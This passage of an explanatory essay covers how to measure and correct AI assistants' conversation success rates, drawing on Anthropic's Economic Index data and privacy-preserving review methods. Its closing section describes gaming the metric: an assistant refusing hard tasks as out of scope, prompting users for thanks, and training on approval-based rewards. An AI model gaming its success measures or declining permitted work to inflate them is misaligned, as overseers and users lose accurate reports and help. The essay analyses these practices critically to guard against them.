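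Weighting by type of request can correct for this, unless people ask harder factual questions on one service than on the other. Copilot is also an imperfect stand-in for other assistants, since the version studied was part of the Bing search engine. The comparison is good evidence that WildChat is unusual, but weaker evidence of how far it differs from ChatGPT or Claude traffic.

Synthetic conversations are the third substitute. The evaluator knows the right label for each one because somebody specified it in advance. However, a model that writes a failed conversation will tend to include the kinds of failure it has learned about. It can't deliberately write a conversation that breaks the visa rule if it hasn't learned that rule. Synthetic conversations may also be tidier than real ones. Tamkin and colleagues spread theirs evenly over 15 languages, but real users' languages and topics are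 far less balanced. Clio's accuracy fell to 84% on synthetic conversations about harmful topics. The researchers attribute part of that drop to Claude's reluctance to write such conversations, which probably made the test data worse.

Using all three substitutes is better than relying on one because they have different weaknesses. If a classifier does well on WildChat but badly on rated conversations, the evaluator at least knows that the classifier's accuracy depends on where the conversations come from.

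### Failures too rare to report

Suppose an assistant gives someone a wrong visa deadline in 1 of every 10,000 conversations. A study of 250,000 conversations would contain about 25 of these errors, enough to meet a minimum group size of 15 conversations but far too few for a minimum of 500. But they probably wouldn't form a separate group, because Clio would place them among other questions about visas or jobs. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding rare but possibly very serious cases.

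Minimum cell sizes can also bias the success rate. Suppose a company publishes the number of successes and failures in 100 categories, each with 300 conversations and 12 failures. If the minimum is 15, the table will omit the failures in every category. A reader who adds up the published numbers will find 28,800 successes and no failures, although 1,200 conversations failed. The company can prevent this by calculating the overall rate before it removes the small cells.

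When Anthropic uses Clio to look for abuse, it doesn't apply the minimum cluster sizes or the final privacy check. A small number of authorized employees can trace the results to individual accounts and read conversations flagged for breaking the rules. The main barrier to checking a success label is therefore a decision about which purposes justify reading people's conversations, and it is reasonable to require a stronger justification for product research than for stopping abuse.

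Aggregation also makes it impossible to ask users what they wanted, because the published totals don't reveal whom to ask.

### Panels, user review and secure audits

Evaluators can recover some of the missing evidence from participants, paid or unpaid, who agree to share their conversations and answer questions about them. *ThoughtTrace* collected its conversations this way. Participants can say what they wanted and whether they got it, and evaluators can read the transcripts to find out why a classifier was wrong.

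However, panel members may not behave like other users, because people who know a researcher will read their conversations may not mention an illness or a debt. An evaluator can use the panel to estimate the classifier's error rate on each type of request, but should be cautious about its estimates for sensitive subjects that the panel rarely raises.

Companies can also link survey and interview answers to usage data without showing anyone the text of conversations. Anthropic started a monthly survey of Claude users and plans to combine it with usage data in a privacy-preserving way. It may also combine research interview participants' answers with aggregated summaries of how they use Claude. If a survey asked whether Claude had met a particular need, the company could compare the answers with the classifier's labels and publish only how often they agreed.

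Users could also review the labels themselves. For example, the assistant could tell a user that it had recorded their visa question as answered, and ask whether that was right. The company would receive the user's reply but not the conversation.

Random noise can protect even the reply. Suppose the user's device flips a coin, sends the real answer if it lands heads, and otherwise sends yes or no at random. If p is the true share of yes answers, the company will receive

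share of yes answers received = 0.5 × p + 0.25

If 60% of the answers the company receives are yes, the true share is about (0.60 − 0.25) / 0.5 = 70%. Nobody can be sure of any one person's true answer. This is a form of differential privacy with an ε of about 1.1, and the company needs more than four times as many answers to get the same precision.

Like other user reports, these reviews would miss the wrong visa answer, because the user believed it.

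Someone has to read the conversation and look up the rule to find that kind of error. A few trained reviewers could do this in a secure facility, with a random sample of conversations they could not copy or take away. They could oversample apparent failures. They would release only the number of labels they had checked and how many were wrong. Reading 400 conversations out of a million would expose 0.04% of them.

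Anthropic already allows a few employees to read conversations for limited purposes, and Tamkin and colleagues' review of 200 real conversations suggests that a similar review of success labels is practical. It would be more informative than another test on WildChat because it would cover the traffic that the success rate describes. Results from independent reviewers would be more credible still, but those reviewers would need more access than the outside researchers in Anthropic's pilot, who never saw a conversation from Claude's users.

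## Turning labels into a success rate that can be compared

Once reviewers have counted how many of a classifier's labels are wrong, an evaluator can use the counts to correct the success rate. The corrected rate is only as accurate as the reviewers' own labels. Comparing two correct rates can still be misleading, because two assistants, or the same assistant in two months, seldom receive the same requests.

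### Correcting for the classifier's mistakes

A classifier labels a conversation a success either because it succeeded and the classifier recognized this, or because it failed and the classifier missed the failure. If p is the true success rate, then

observed rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

Solving for p gives the correction:

p = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

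For example, a classifier might label 67% of conversations as successes, while recognizing 90% of actual successes (sensitivity 0.9) and 60% of actual failures (specificity 0.6). The corrected success rate is then (0.67 + 0.6 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.6 − 1) = 0.27 / 0.5 = 54%. This matches the observed rate, because if 540 of 1,000 conversations succeeded, the classifier would label 486 of them as successes and mislabel 184 of the 460 failures as successes, for a total of 670.

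The size and direction of the error depend on the true rate.

| True success rate | Rate this classifier reports |
|---|---|
| 30% | 55% |
| 54% | 67% |
| 80% | 80% |
| 95% | 87.5% |

At a true success rate of 80%, the two kinds of mistake happen to cancel out. Differences between true rates appear half as large as they are, because sensitivity + specificity − 1 is 0.5. If an assistant's true rate rises from 54% to 64%, the reported rate rises only from 67% to 72%.

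For the same reason, the correction magnifies uncertainty. If the evaluator estimated specificity from 100 failed conversations, the true value could easily be between 0.5 and 0.7, which puts the corrected rate between 43% and 62%. Finding and checking more failures would narrow this range, but running the classifier on another million conversations would not.

The formula can also give impossible answers. This classifier would report a success rate of about 40% even if every conversation failed. If it reports 35% for some kind of task, the corrected rate is −10%. Unless the sample is tiny, a negative rate means the error rates are wrong for that kind of task.

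### When the reference labels are doubtful

To measure sensitivity and specificity, an evaluator has to treat a set of labels, usually from people, as correct. If those people labeled a random sample, the formula recovers the success rate they would have reported had they labeled every conversation, along with any error in that rate.

Suppose the classifier has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.6 against a strict labeler, but 0.8 and 0.7 against a lenient one. Correcting an observed success rate of 67% for classifier error then gives 54% with the strict labels and 74% with the lenient ones. Real labelers can differ even more. Of the two researchers who checked completion labels for *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, one judged 54% of the conversations completed and the other judged 83% of the same conversations completed.

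The classifier's measured sensitivity and specificity don't reflect mistakes it shares with the labelers, such as accepting the wrong visa deadline. If the classifier and the labelers agree on every conversation, both measures are 1, and the formula leaves the inflated success rate unchanged.

Labelers' random mistakes can also make the correction harmful. If a classifier is perfect but labelers get 10% of their labels wrong, its measured sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 on a test sample with equal numbers of successes and failures. In ordinary traffic, where 90% of conversations succeed, it correctly classifies 90% as successes, but the formula raises this success rate to 100%. This could easily happen in practice, because evaluators often oversample failures to have enough to test on.

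Better reference labels are the best remedy. A few hundred conversations labeled by someone who looked up the facts, checked the records and asked the user are probably more useful than thousands labeled quickly. An evaluator who has only doubtful labels can apply the correction separately for each labeler and publish the range, which here is 54% to 74%.

### Why averages can be useful when single labels are not

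In the example with 1,000 conversations, 184 of the 670 success labels (27%) and 54 of the 330 failure labels (16%) are wrong, so the label of a single conversation is unreliable. Averages can still rank groups of conversations correctly, which is probably why Microsoft's completion rates tracked users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings across work activities. But averaging removes only random mistakes. In a sample of a million conversations, the sampling error of a 67% rate is about 0.1 points, while the classifier's mistakes in the example raise the rate by 13 points.

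The table shows how much the corrected success rates depend on whether the classifier's error rates are the same for every kind of task. It lists the success rates for everyday personal tasks and software development from Anthropic's January 2026 report, corrected using two sets of invented error rates, both with a sensitivity of 0.9.

| Assumed specificity | Personal tasks (reported 78%) | Software (reported 61%) |
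|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for both | 76% | 42% |
| 0.4 for personal tasks, 0.8 for software | 60% | 59% |

The reported 17-point gap doubles under the first assumption and almost disappears under the second. The second is plausible because broken code often produces an error message that the user pastes into the chat, while bad personal advice may cause no trouble until weeks later. The opposite is also possible, since a classifier that can't run a program may pass one that doesn't work.

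The evaluator needs reference labels for each kind of task in the comparison. A test set of 200 conversations spread evenly over 20 kinds of task has only 10 of each, so it makes sense to concentrate on the few comparisons that matter most.

### Anthropic's measured rates

Anthropic's Economic Index, a series of reports on how people use Claude, has published success rates for several groups of conversations. The November 2025 figures below come from the January report and mostly reflect Claude Sonnet 4.5. The March report also compared people who had signed up at least six months earlier with newer users, using data from February 2026. The February rates are as reported by the trade publication PPC Land.

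| Data from | Group | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Conversations in the Claude.ai app | 67% |
| November 2025 | Records from the API (the programming interface) | 49% |
| November 2025 | Everyday personal tasks in the app | 78% |
| November 2025 | Software development in the app | 61% |
| November 2025 | App tasks needing less than a high-school education | 70% |
| November 2025 | App tasks needing a college education | 66% |
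| February 2026 | Users who signed up at least six months earlier | 73.1% |
| February 2026 | Newer users | 66.7% |

Claude judged all of these outcomes, and Anthropic claims only that its measures are directionally accurate.

The API records are single exchanges, while the app records are whole conversations, so the 18-point gap between their success rates doesn't show that Claude works less well for businesses. If Claude gets half of its first answers right and users get half of the others fixed by asking again, 50% of first exchanges succeed, compared with 75% of whole conversations. The app's rate therefore reflects users' persistence as well as Claude's answers.

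Differences in the tasks seem to explain less of the gap. Programming and mathematical tasks made up 52% of API records and 36% of app conversations. If these tasks had a success rate of 61% in the app, raising their share there to 52% would lower the app's overall rate by only one or two points. API tasks also should have been easier because they were shorter, at an estimated 1.7 hours of human work compared with 3.1 hours in the app.

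These success rates also affect estimates of productivity growth. Anthropic had calculated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labor productivity growth. In its summary of the January report, Anthropic (2026) lowered this to 1.2 points after adjusting for task success rates in the app, and to 1.0 using the rates in the API. If the classifier is too lenient, the adjusted estimates are still too high.

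### How long a task Claude can complete

Anthropic also compared success with task length, measured as Claude's estimate of how long a person would need to do the task alone. In the API data, the success rate fell from around 60% for tasks of less than an hour to roughly 45% for tasks of five hours or more. A straight line fitted to the data crosses 50% at 3.5 hours. In the app, success fell much more slowly. Extrapolating that line gives a 50% success rate at about 19 hours, assuming the decline continues at the same pace.

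METR, an organization that tests AI systems, put the corresponding length for Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 2 hours. METR gives every model the same set of software tasks, while Anthropic's data contain the tasks users chose to give Claude. Anthropic points out that if people avoid tasks they expect to fail, the observed success rate overstates what Claude can do. Suppose Claude could complete 30 of 100 ten-hour tasks, and users foresee 50 of the 70 failures and do those tasks themselves. Claude then gets the other 50 tasks and completes 30, so its observed success rate is 60% instead of 30%.

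Scientists seem to make such choices. Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026) analyzed 207,000 research sessions with Claude. According to Business Science Daily's summary, *AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026), their use of AI is concentrated on work that the model already does well, and the problems they consider hardest get less of it.

Selection can also lower the rate, because people have little reason to ask for help with something they can easily do themselves. Claude estimated that users could have completed 96% of the everyday personal requests without it, but only 82% of the software requests. It isn't clear which effect is stronger overall. For very long tasks, selection probably raises the rate on balance, because setting up such a task takes effort and few people would bother if they expected it to fail.

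Classifier errors make these lengths even less certain. With the illustrative sensitivity of 0.9 and specificity of 0.6, a reported rate of 50% would mean a true rate of only 20%, and a true rate of 50% would be reported as 65%. API tasks of less than an hour had a reported rate of only about 60%. If the classifier were that lenient, the true rate for those tasks would be below 50%, and the 3.5-hour length would fall to less than one hour.

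### Later Economic Index reports

The March report describes experienced users as having a 10% higher success rate. This is a relative difference (73.1 / 66.7 = 1.10), and the absolute gap is 6.4 percentage points. If the two groups together cover everyone in the app, the overall rate in February was between 66.7% and 73.1%, compared with 67% in November.

That may be a small improvement, but Claude was also handling different requests. Personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total and coursework fell from 19% to 12%, partly because many students were on winter break. Anthropic's Super Bowl advertising also brought in many first-time users, according to PPC Land.

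The main findings of Anthropic's next report, published in June (Anthropic, 2026), don't include a new success rate. They do include a classifier's finding that 93% of conversations produced an "artifact", meaning a main output such as an explanation, a document or a piece of code. Free Press Journal's *AI Adoption Soars as Anthropic Report Highlights Productivity Gains* (2026) described this as 93% of conversations producing "useful outcomes". The classifier recorded what kind of output Claude produced, not whether it was good, so the wrong visa answer would count toward the 93%.

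In mid-November, Anthropic's page for the Index still listed its last update as June 26, 2026, so the February figures appear to be the latest success rates in the series.

### How a better assistant can have a falling rate

When an assistant improves, people start to trust it with harder work. In this invented example, the new version succeeds more often on both easy and hard requests, but its overall success rate is lower because a larger share of its requests are hard.

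| Requests | Old version: share | Old version: success | New version: share | New version: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 80% | 90% | 50% | 94% |
| Hard | 20% | 40% | 50% | 50% |
| All | 100% | 80% | 100% | 72% |

This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined. Anthropic warns that the same thing could happen in its own data. It expects people to bring harder tasks as Claude improves, and says a better model might not show a higher success rate at a given task length.

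The standard remedy is to choose one mix of tasks and apply it to both versions:

fixed-mix rate = Σ wₖ × rₖ

Here rₖ is the success rate for task type k, and wₖ is that type's share in the chosen mix. With the old version's mix, the new version scores 0.8 × 94% + 0.2 × 50% = 85%, an improvement of 5 points. With the new version's mix, the old version would have scored 65%, so the improvement is 7 points. Either mix is acceptable, but the evaluator should choose one before seeing the results and then keep it. The ordinary rate is also worth publishing because it describes what users experienced.

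The mix of conversations can change even within a week. In the June data, personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to just under 50% on weekends. If personal conversations succeeded 78% of the time and all others 61%, the overall rate would be 67% on weekdays and 69% on weekends, even though Claude had not changed. Two samples being compared should therefore cover the same days of the week, and preferably the same part of the school year.

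The task mix can matter in real data, as it did in Anthropic's comparison of new and experienced users. In the simplest regression, experienced users were about 5 percentage points more likely to have a successful conversation. The difference fell to about 3 points when the researchers compared users within the same narrow task, such as analyzing the finances of a specific company. It was about 4 points after they also controlled for the model, the type of use, the country and other factors.

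Differences in tasks may explain some of the gap, but probably not all of it. The rest might come from practice, survivorship bias, or both. People who got little out of Claude in their first months may have stopped using it, and the data include only those who stayed.

Comparisons between places have the same problem. Across countries, success was lower where users' prompts took more years of education to understand. Across US states it was higher, but that relationship was no longer significant once Anthropic controlled for other factors. Anthropic suggests that people in more educated countries may attempt harder tasks, so the pattern across countries does not show that education makes people worse at using Claude.

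Holding the mix of categories fixed does not control for changes in difficulty within a category. As Anthropic notes, "debugging" can mean fixing a small error or reworking an entire program. If users shift from small fixes to large reworks, the category's share stays the same while its tasks get harder. Splitting each category by estimated task length helps, though the estimates also come from a model.

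A randomized experiment is better, because randomly assigning users to the old or new version during the same weeks means both versions start with similar requests. Users of the better version may bring harder tasks over time, so the first few days give the fairest comparison of quality. Later weeks show how users respond to the improvement. If their success rate falls while they bring harder tasks, the new version may be helping them more.

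### When a team is rewarded on the rate

A success rate becomes less trustworthy once somebody's bonus depends on it, because the people who build an assistant can often raise the rate more easily by changing which conversations count, or how they look to the classifier, than by helping more users.

Closing conversations early can inflate the success rate. If a chat closes after five minutes of silence instead of an hour, a user who comes back after 20 minutes to say that the fix didn't work has to start a new conversation, and the old one still counts as a success. An evaluator can detect this by counting how many users return with the same problem within a week.

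Another way to raise the rate is to refuse hard tasks. Suppose the old version in the table above gets 1,000 requests and completes 800 of them. If it starts declining 150 of the 200 hard ones as "out of scope", and the evaluator leaves declined requests out of the denominator, its rate rises from 80% to 87% (740 / 850), even though it completes 60 fewer requests. Publishing the number of refusals and the total number of successes would reveal the change. Some refusals are right, so the goal shouldn't be to eliminate them.

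Prompting for thanks is harder to detect. If every reply ends with "Did that help?", many users will politely say yes, and a classifier that reads their messages will count more failures as successes. In the earlier example, with a true rate of 54%, suppose the share of failures counted as successes rises from 40% to 60%. The reported rate climbs from 67% to 76%, although nobody has received better help. Correcting with the old specificity gives 72%, an apparent improvement of 18 points. The evaluator therefore has to measure the classifier's error rates again after any change that affects how conversations end.

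Even an honest team that tries 50 changes and keeps the ones that raise the success rate will probably keep some that only make the classifier label more conversations as successes, without resolving more tasks. Training a model directly on the classifier's labels is riskier, since training can find such changes much faster than a team can. OpenAI's experience with thumbs ratings shows that a reward based on users' approval can contribute to making a model worse.

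The safest arrangement is to have people outside the team check a random sample against records and facts, and to keep that sample out of the team's targets and training data. The team can then use the classifier's rate to look for problems, while the company judges the team's progress by the outside check.

### What a published rate should state

- What counted as success, and whether the judge was the user, a labeler, a model or a record.
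- Whether the rate covers turns, goals or conversations, and how many the evaluator excluded and why.
- Which product, models and dates the sample covers, and how the evaluator drew it.
- Which classifier produced the labels, its sensitivity and specificity for each main kind of task, and who or what supplied the reference labels.
- The observed rate and the corrected rate, with a range that includes uncertainty about the classifier's errors.
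- The mix of tasks, the rate for each kind, and a fixed-mix rate for any comparison over time.
- Any change to the classifier, the prompt or the product since the previous figure.
- Whether anyone is paid, or any model trained, to raise the rate.
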